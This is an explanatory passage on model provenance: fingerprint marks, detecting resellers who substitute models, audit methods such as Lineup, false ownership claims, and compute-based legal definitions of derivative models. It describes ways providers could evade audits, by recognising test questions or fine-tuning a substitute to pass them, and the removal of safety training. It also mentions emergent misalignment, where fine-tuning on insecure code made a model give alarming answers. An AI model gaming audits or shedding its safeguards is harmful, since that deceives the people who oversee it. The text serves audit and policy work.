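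The teams disagree partly about what counts as a mark surviving. Russinovich and colleagues calculated how many rounds of questions an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two different secret answers. After three passes through the training data, the owner would need between 1 and 35 rounds in every setting except one, which would take 270. The other teams instead report the share of secret answers that the model gave.

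These measures can give opposite impressions of the same model. If a model gives each secret answer 5% of the time, one round of ten questions detects the mark in only 9% of tests, but ten rounds detect it in 95%. The extra rounds also produce more false positives. If an unrelated model gives each secret answer by chance 1 time in 1,000, ten rounds raise the false positive rate from one in 22,000 to about one in 240.

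The teams also planted the mark differently. Russinovich and colleagues trained all the weights in their main experiments, and their marks began at 94% to 100% strength. *EverTracer* (2025), another comparison of planted marks, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues each used LoRA with the same settings for every design. Sun and colleagues also used LoRA, but had to reconstruct the list of answers and the background instructions because the official code didn't include them. Their model gave only seven of the ten answers before fine-tuning. A weaker mark and fewer rounds of questions probably explain much of the gap, but none of these experiments varied one condition at a time.

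Results for an older design, Instructional Fingerprinting, conflict in a similar way. The design teaches a model to give one fixed answer to several strange prompts. After models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, Xiong and colleagues still detected the mark 100% of the time, while Xu, Tian and colleagues detected it 0% of the time on two models and 12.5% on a third. Xiong and colleagues describe a version that plants the mark through an adapter, and Xu, Tian and colleagues tested one that uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the two results may be for different versions of the mark.

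### What a planted mark is good for

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that determined adversaries could remove or suppress most planted marks while leaving the model almost as useful. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent.

Many people who reuse a model without permission or credit may not go to that trouble. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders used its answers to show that it was derived without credit from another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A planted mark would suit cases like this, where someone has changed a model a little and released it under a new name.

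Separate marks could also help trace leaks. Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, was a version the company had shared privately with early users. If each copy had contained a different mark, the company might have been able to tell whose copy leaked. Training a mark into hundreds of copies would be expensive, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Prompt2Fingerprint*, 2026) built a generator that turns a written description of a mark into a LoRA update. The owner trains the generator once and can then mark each new copy without training the model again.

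A secret answer can also help distinguish copied weights from distillation. When Sun and colleagues distilled marked models into students, none of the five older designs passed to the students, probably because the training data didn't include the secret questions. The researchers' own mark, a characteristic way of structuring conclusions, did pass, so it can't distinguish copying from distillation.

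If Clerk gave several of Alder's secret answers, Alder's maker would have good grounds to ask for Clerk's weights. An examiner could then test whether the two models' hidden units match, a test that doesn't depend on the mark. A dated record of the questions and an early copy of Alder that gives the same answers would strengthen the maker's case.

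## Models served or claimed under another model's name

Harbour gave a new name to someone else's model. A company can also do the reverse and put a well-known name on a different model. For example, a reseller might charge for a leading model but run a cheaper one. A developer might also falsely claim that a rival's model is a copy of its own.

### What resellers sell

Some customers buy access to the leading AI companies' models from unofficial resellers because the companies don't serve their countries or because they can't afford the official prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

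The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers in late 2025. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a model specially written questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was not the model the reseller advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In three more cases, the best match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

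On services whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one case in 24, which can't explain 11 mismatches. But LLMmap identified another company's model in only four of the 11. In the other seven, it identified a different model from the same maker, and two of those, GPT-4o and GPT-5, cost more than the "mini" versions the reseller advertised. A reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models. The trial on known services did not include either pair.

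Passing a fingerprint check doesn't guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. Higher prices didn't predict better accuracy.

### Comparing two samples of answers

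A buyer who can also query the genuine model can compare the two directly. Models choose their words partly at random, so the buyer needs several answers to each prompt from both. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the gap between the two samples with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD} = a_{\text{genuine}} + a_{\text{service}} - 2a_{\text{between}}$$

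Each of the first two terms is the average agreement between two answers from the same source, and $a_{\text{between}}$ is the average agreement between an answer from one source and an answer from the other.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The genuine model says red 70% of the time and blue 30%, while the service says red 40% and blue 60%. Two answers from the genuine model agree 58% of the time, two from the service agree 52% of the time, and one from each agree 46% of the time. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the proportions were the same. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts have the same word or character. It then shuffles the answers between the two samples many times to find out how often chance would produce a discrepancy at least as large.

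With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected quantization or a hidden watermark in the text 77% of the time. After a model was fine-tuned for only 42 steps on programming examples, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The test detects any change in the answers, including changes caused by quantization or faulty software, so a difference doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. The size of the difference doesn't show the cause either, because some offerings differed from the published weights as much as a completely different model would.

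A test of descent should not have this sensitivity, because it should still recognise a model after quantization or fine-tuning. A regulator may prefer a sensitive test, because a safety assessment applies to a model as the provider runs it. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) asks models for random sequences of two words and uses the patterns to tell apart 237 configurations of 25 models. With 32 questions, the method picked the right configuration 77% of the time. It was much worse at noticing configurations it had never seen. When these made up 10% of the total, it flagged 41% of them, and 23% of its flags were correct.

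### Why honest services fail

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists five kinds of provider behaviour, from an honest company whose software handles text or rounding slightly differently to one that recognises audits and sends them to the real model. An equality test can reject all but the last.

Honest providers also change the instructions that precede a conversation, the amount of reasoning and the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B as a coding service in nine legitimate configurations and tried six published tests on it. Every test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. Three of them, including the test from Gao and colleagues, did so whenever reasoning was off.

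When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, their own measurements of coding behaviour led to false accusations 23.7% of the time. The rate rose to 37.0% with four times as many tasks, because the extra data made the test better at detecting a real difference unrelated to substitution.

A more lenient threshold doesn't solve this. Three of the honest configurations were further from the default than three altered versions of the model, one of which no longer refused harmful requests. Any threshold that cleared the honest configurations would also have cleared all three altered versions.

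Lu and colleagues instead compare the service with every permitted configuration and accuse the provider only if none of them fits. If the provider is using one of these configurations, the comparison with that one wrongly fails at most 5% of the time, so the procedure falsely accuses the provider no more often than that. The rate of false accusations against the Qwen service fell from 68.6% to 1.4%. All the evidence must fit the same configuration. Otherwise, a substitute could pass by resembling one configuration in its coding and another in its factual answers. The main difficulty is that someone has to list the permitted configurations in advance, and providers often don't document them.

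Detection is harder still when a provider replaces only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this case that requires the weights of the advertised model. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the average surprise expected at that point under the model's probabilities, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Changing the settings without changing the model tends to shift the scores of all the answers together. The program searches for the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one in 740 answers from the claimed model would score that high.

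Across 26 honest offerings of two open models, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three settings, where the substitute was an earlier Qwen model of the same size as the current one. Two older tests detected no substitution in the main comparison once the researchers allowed for the same range of honest settings.

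### When a substitute continues the conversation

All these tests assume that a model has a stable style of its own. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model partly takes on the style of whichever model wrote the earlier replies in a conversation. A reseller could therefore start a conversation with the genuine model and switch to a cheaper one, whose replies would partly match the genuine model's style. The later replies account for most of the cost because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message.

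Tian trained a classifier to recognise models from their writing. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 from the start of a conversation, the classifier detected the substitution 97% of the time. When DeepSeek took over after four of Sonnet's replies, the detection rate fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. The drop was much smaller when the genuine model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

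Across ten pairs of models, switching to the substitute mid-conversation raised the classifier's log-odds that the genuine model had written the reply by 6.52 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 680. To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier replies but kept the customer's next question the same. Rewriting them in a third model's style made the substitute's reply more like that model's, so the style of the earlier replies influenced the substitute as well as their content. The effect was still present six turns later. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch raised detection of DeepSeek to 83%, but did not improve detection of MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data.

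Short test questions, such as requests for a random digit, avoid this problem. They exposed every substitute, before and after the switch. But a long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers to these questions. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who compared long conversations with fresh ones would have wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test, used this way, rejected all nine genuine models in at least 55% of attempts.

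Tian's solution, Lineup, compares replies to the same conversation:

1. The auditor takes a conversation with the service and sends everything before a chosen reply to the official model, including any replies a substitute may have written.
2. The official model answers four times.
3. A program scores the four official replies and the service's reply by how much each resembles the official model's usual writing.
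4. The program ranks the service's reply among the five, repeats the process at later turns and combines the results.

If $r$ of the $m$ official replies score lower than the service's reply, and there are no ties, the p-value for that turn is

$$u = \frac{r + V}{m+1}$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An honest service's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, whatever scoring method the auditor uses. It will come last in a given turn one time in five, but last in all four turns only one time in 625. A single turn is weak evidence. Even if a substitute always came last, $u$ would be below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. Lineup therefore combines the turns with Fisher's method.

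In tests on Sonnet and Sol, with six pairs of genuine model and substitute, Lineup had a false positive rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of the substitutes after four turns. Detection ranged from 57% to 97% across pairs. The 16 official replies for Sonnet cost about $0.45.

| Audit | Substitute after a switch | Honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, one reply (Sonnet) | 54–72% detected | 6–10% flagged |
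| Random-number questions, compared with fresh conversations | 100% detected | 24–100% flagged for five of nine models |
| Lineup, four replies | 81% detected | 5.6% flagged |
| Lineup with a richer comparison of the texts, four replies | 100% detected | 5% flagged |

Much of Lineup's advantage over the classifier comes from using four replies. A classifier that also used four, with a threshold set on recent honest conversations, detected 77%. Auditors rarely have such conversations, and Lineup doesn't need them, but it does need access to the official model at nearly the same time. In an earlier trial, Tian collected the official replies two to four days late, and Lineup rejected three of 24 honest conversations. The experiments covered only ordinary chat, not coding agents that run tools.

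### Questions a provider can't prepare for

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that light fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass some audits as a stronger one. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a provider is serving the model it claims if the provider could have known what the auditor would ask.

Keeping the exact wording of audit questions secret doesn't prevent cheating if the questions are easy to recognise. Tian trained a simple program that spotted 98% of common audit questions and wrongly flagged only 1% of real customers' requests. A provider with such a program could use the advertised model for audit questions and a different model for everyone else's requests.

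*KBF* (2026) tests a model with questions about obscure facts near the limit of its knowledge, and an auditor can replace the questions for each new version. Tian's program recognised none of these questions without examples, and 40% after seeing one. Lineup goes further by using the customer's ordinary messages as the test. Auditors should also keep the scoring method private, because in a trial with open models, a provider that knew it could reduce Lineup's detection rate from 90% to 78%. Attested inference would remove the need for test questions, but few services offer it.

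### False claims of ownership

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that common methods of proving model ownership protect against dishonest copiers but not dishonest accusers. An accuser can look for unusual inputs to which independent models respond in the same way, then present the matching responses as proof of copying.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the weight fingerprint SELF, showed a weakness in HuRef, an older method whose fingerprint depends on both the model's weights and a chosen input. They searched for an input that would make Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike, and raised their similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

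An accuser may be able to make two models look more alike just by choosing among standard sets of questions, without searching for special inputs. Under REEF, which compares models' internal states, the similarity between Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B was 0.20 with one standard set and 0.68 with another. The researchers who reported these scores were testing REEF as a rival to their own method, which uses no inputs, but their experiments show why the accuser shouldn't be the only one choosing the questions.

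Suppose Harbour had trained Clerk from scratch, and Alder's maker accused Harbour of copying. If Alder's maker had to choose its test inputs before Clerk's release, it couldn't search for ones that made Clerk look like Alder. This rule is needed to prevent false accusations, but it isn't enough. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could register misleading inputs in advance and use them against independent models that appear later.

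A neutral examiner should therefore draw new questions for each case, record their hash before the test and reveal them afterwards, so that Harbour can repeat the test. Both sides also need to agree in advance on the measure and the threshold, or the accuser could try several of each and report the most damaging result.

The examiner should put the same questions to known descendants of Alder and to unrelated control models, preferably ones whose purpose and training data are similar to Clerk's. Even if Clerk matches Alder better than every control, the p-value can't be below 1/20 with 19 controls, or below 1/100 with 99. For a formal finding, the examiner should have temporary access to both models' weights, as SELF's developers propose.

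A dispute over a hosted service also needs a neutral examiner, but here the controls are the genuine model's answers, collected at the same time, in the same conversations and in every permitted configuration. Passing one check doesn't show that the genuine model will answer later requests, because a reseller can change models at any time. In the reseller study, Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to repeat a few checks every day or every few thousand requests and to publish the raw answers so that others can examine them later.

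## Legal definitions that count training compute

A regulator who has established that Clerk descends from Alder must still decide whether Clerk is legally a new model, and whether Harbour or Alder's maker has to answer for it. Several recent laws and bills decide this by counting training compute, the number of calculations that went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For most language models, a good approximation is

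$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Reading one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

### The European one-third rule

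The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the amount. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

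Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

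For the 8-billion-weight model, the line is at $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes at most $4.8 \times 10^{18}$, which is 50,000 times less. With full fine-tuning, the size of the model cancels out:

$$\frac{6PD_{\text{new}}}{6PD_{\text{old}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}$$

The rule is therefore roughly a limit on the amount of training data. To exceed it, the developer would need about 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original model was trained on. The Commission chose a relative limit partly so that people who modify small models and people who modify large ones face the same test. Harbour's day of training on contracts would fall far below the limit.

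If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's compute, a fixed limit applies instead. It is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. These limits can be much stricter than the usual one:

| Original model's training compute | Limit if the modifier knows it | Limit if the modifier doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
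| $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP (systemic risk) | $10^{26}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

A company planning heavy training on a very large model could thus become a provider only because the original developer kept its compute secret. This should be uncommon for open models, since the company can estimate the original compute from the number of weights, which is public, and the number of training tokens, which many developers state. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate.

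### The same weights, a different answer

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the provider uses and whether or not the model is already on the market. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the result as "never a new model". Clerk would therefore legally be Alder if Alder's maker had trained it, but it would be a new model with a new provider if Harbour had produced the same file with half of Alder's training compute.

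This is odd as an account of identity but reasonable as a way to assign responsibility. Alder's maker already has a provider's duties and must keep its documents and risk assessments up to date for as long as the model is in use, so nothing is lost by treating the maker's later versions of Alder as one model. But when an outsider does the training, the maker may know nothing about the new data.

It can be unclear who did the training. Harbour might fine-tune Alder through a service run by Alder's maker, without holding the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases, which would suggest that the maker did the training. Harbour could also become a provider without changing any weights. If Alder's maker had clearly excluded the EU market and Harbour built Alder into a product sold there, the Commission would consider Harbour the provider.

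A modifier who exceeds the compute threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data the modifier added. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is also among the most capable models, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risk.

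The guidelines compare a single modification with "the original model" and have a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose three companies train a model further, one after another, each using 30% of Alder's original training compute. The later training adds up to 90% of the original compute, but no company has crossed the one-third threshold.

The rules for totalling compute also treat merging and distillation differently. For the systemic-risk threshold, a merged model's total includes the compute behind every set of weights that went into it. If Alder's maker had used $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train Alder and $8 \times 10^{23}$ on each of two fine-tunes, neither fine-tune would reach the threshold of $10^{25}$. A model made by averaging their weights would total $1.06 \times 10^{25}$, although averaging takes hardly any compute. A distilled student's total excludes the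 compute that trained its teacher. The developer has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless the answers are publicly available, but that is usually a small fraction of what it took to train the teacher.

### Composer 2

Very few modifications use a third of the original model's training compute, but at least one well-known model, Cursor's Composer 2, appears to have used far more. Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, released the model in March 2026 and presented it as its own. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI.

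VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn found out within hours by passing Cursor's network traffic through a program on his own computer. The model name in an outgoing request contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of inspection, and the company soon closed the gap, but 2.6 million people had viewed the post. The discovery did not require the statistical tests researchers have developed. Fynn pointed out that Cursor could easily have changed the model name, so it would have been weak evidence if Cursor had denied the finding.

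Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 started from an open model. He said about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's training. "This is why evals are very different," he added, in a post quoted in techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, acknowledged that the company should have named the base model in its announcement.

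In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor therefore did not steal the model, but this doesn't settle whether it met the licence's terms on naming.

Cursor soon published the details in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, which names Kimi K2.5 as the base. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then trained all the weights with reinforcement learning. Rush thanks the team behind Kimi K2.5 in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

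If the base used an amount of compute $b$, and this was a quarter of the total, then Cursor's own training used

$$4b - b = 3b$$

That is three times the compute of the original model and nine times the Commission's limit. Robinson's figure is rough, and he didn't specify what it included. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts at each task, and for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. But even if only a fifth of Cursor's compute qualified, it would still be 60% of the original's, which is over the limit. Cursor's use of low-precision arithmetic doesn't lower the total, because the Commission counts operations equally regardless of precision.

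Under the guidelines, Composer 2 would be a new model in the EU, with Cursor as its provider. Cursor could argue that a programming model isn't general-purpose, because the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. That argument might be difficult to make, because the Commission counts code as text and Cursor's report describes Composer 2 answering questions and writing plans as well as editing programs.

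Composer 2 might also pose systemic risk in the legal sense. Its total training compute would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP if training K2.5 took more than $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, which corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens if only the 32 billion active weights count. That amount of data is plausible for such a model, since one of the much smaller models in the Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

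When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said it had built the model from the same Kimi checkpoint. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's training accounted for 85% of the total compute, or about 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model.

None of this training changed the origin of the weights, which is what matters for some purposes. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes an investigation by two US House committees into the spread of Chinese models through American companies. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk. Composer 2 can count as Cursor's model in EU documentation and still be a derivative of a Chinese model for the purposes of Congress.

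### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and sets a fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the total for a "frontier model" includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning" or other material modification. If training Alder took $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Clerk is therefore a frontier model too, even if its fine-tuning took only a day.

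That doesn't make Harbour responsible for it. The duties fall on a "frontier developer", which is one that has trained a frontier model and has "used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The more natural reading is that only Harbour's own training counts, although someone could argue that Harbour used Alder's compute by building on the result. On the more natural reading, Harbour could release a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

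New York's RAISE Act will have nearly the same definition of a frontier model as California's law, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as copied almost word for word. The definition counts the compute used for the original training run and for any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

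According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The alert describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. On that wording alone, the outcome for Harbour would depend on whether fine-tuning a frontier model counts as training one. Lawmakers meant the amendment to bring New York closer to California, so a regulator would have good reason to adopt California's narrower approach.

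The European and Californian tests can give opposite answers, as these invented cases show. They assume that California counts only a company's own compute.

| Original training | Later training by another company | New provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ | No | No |
| $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | No |
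| $10^{27}$ FLOP | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | No | Yes |
| $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes |

The second case shows a gap in California's law. The finished model is a frontier model because its training took $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in total. But neither company used $10^{26}$ FLOP by itself, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to meet the law's requirements for it. In the third case, the later training is enormous but uses only 20% as much compute as the original training, which is too little to meet the EU's relative test.

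Composer 2 is probably outside both state laws. Its total training compute would exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP only if K2.5 had used more than $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, equivalent to training on about 130 trillion tokens. That is more than three times the largest amount in the Commission's examples.

### Earlier and proposed rules

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with fine-tuning more directly. It would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is 30% of the training compute of an original that only just met the compute threshold, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for an original ten times as large. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53, which a later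 Assembly analysis calls "much narrower", has no separate rule for fine-tuned models.

New York's original RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute used to train the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed this clause along with a $100 million cost threshold. The law will therefore not cover a small model trained on a frontier model's answers, even if it can do much of what the frontier model can.

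In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create a national system. Three representatives from each party introduced it on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports a threshold of more than $10^{26}$ operations, which officials could adjust. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would also write rules on "modification criteria", so the bill leaves at least part of the question about derivatives for later.

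The bill is still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for the committee to consider it in September with new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

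### A measure of effort

Compute measures how much work a developer did, but very little work can change a model's behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples of insecure code to make GPT-4o give alarming answers to unrelated questions. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, they totalled 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on that much data would take less than a millionth of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to stop DeepSeek-R1 from censoring its answers.

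The indicator can also overstate how much a model has changed. A company that trained an open model on another 5 trillion tokens of ordinary web text would become a provider, even if the new model answered most questions much as the original did.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence against the Commission's rule than others. R1 1776, Perplexity's version, behaves very differently on Chinese politics, but its scores in maths and general knowledge barely moved. That doesn't seem to be a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the full test and the one-third indicator probably give the same result. They can give different results when someone removes the safety training from a systemic-risk model with little compute. The model's capabilities stay the same, but it may now help with tasks it used to refuse, which could be a significant change in systemic risk.

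The Commission has left some uncertainty about such cases. In the guidelines, the one-third figure is only "indicative" and each case needs its own assessment, so a regulator could in principle treat a dangerous modification that used little compute as creating a new provider. The Commission's question-and-answer page states more definitely that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A small company that relied on that page would have reason to feel misled if the Commission later applied the broader test.

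If the modifier isn't a provider, much of the responsibility seems to stay with the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. That expectation is fair for the removal of safety training, which is a well-known possibility that a developer can test for before releasing the weights. It is less fair for emergent misalignment, which surprised the researchers who discovered it. The original developer also can't withdraw public weights from someone who has already copied them.

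### Why regulators use compute anyway

The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable measure at present. A developer can calculate compute from two numbers before training starts, so Harbour would know whether it was about to become a provider. If the law depended on how Clerk behaved, Harbour might find out only after it had paid for the training.

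The rule also spares many people who modify models from a provider's full duties. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and argued that a small modification shouldn't burden them with all of those duties. By Alibaba's count, other people have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen alone. Most are probably harmless, and no regulator could examine them all. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the criterion and described it as a rule mainly for the future. Composer 2 suggests that companies with large budgets soon began making modifications that do meet it.

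This is a good defence of the rule for documentation and copyright duties, which concern training data, because a developer who uses a lot of compute has usually added a lot of data. It is weaker for safety duties, because fine-tuning compute is a poor guide to how much of the original safety assessment still applies.

### What could replace it

A law could rely on direct tests of a model's capabilities. The EU already does this to a limited extent, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if training it took less than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The guidelines also leave open the option of using benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. Such tests would come closer to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, and would identify a distilled student model that compute thresholds miss.

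A capability score depends on how the examiner runs the test. Kimi K3 scored almost nine points higher on one set of legal tasks when run with different software. If a legal threshold fell between those two scores, whether the model was regulated would depend on which laboratory tested it. Capability tests would also miss a derivative that was no more capable than its parent but more likely to cause harm, so testing would need to cover refusals and other safety behaviour. The Commission warns that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. Testing is more realistic for derivatives of the few most capable models than for every model on Hugging Face.

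Another approach is to regulate companies, which avoids having to decide when one model becomes another. New York has moved partly in this direction. Its amended RAISE Act identifies "large" frontier developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a very large one would have revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes fine-tuning and modification in that spending, so a company couldn't avoid the higher tiers by building only on other people's models.

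Rules based on company size are easy to check, because revenue appears in accounts, and they apply to a company's whole way of working. But a small company can make a dangerous derivative. California's legislature acknowledged a similar problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These laws also still use compute to decide which companies are frontier developers before sorting them by size.

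The broadest alternative is to apply some duties to every derivative. Those duties would then apply however little compute Harbour used. New York's abandoned distillation clause would have partly done this by covering models that share no weights with a frontier model, but only those above its $5 million limit. Applying full provider duties to every derivative would burden hundreds of thousands of hobbyists and small firms. Making the original developer responsible for every derivative would be just as hard to justify, and might persuade developers to stop publishing weights.

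Lighter duties would avoid most of these problems. A law could require anyone who releases a derivative commercially to name the parent model and state whether they repeated its safety tests. Cursor could have complied by adding a sentence to its announcement. A buyer of Clerk would learn that Alder's safety results might no longer apply, and a security agency could trace a fault in Alder to products that contain it. Heavier duties could still depend on compute, with a separate rule for modifications that weaken the safeguards of the most capable models.

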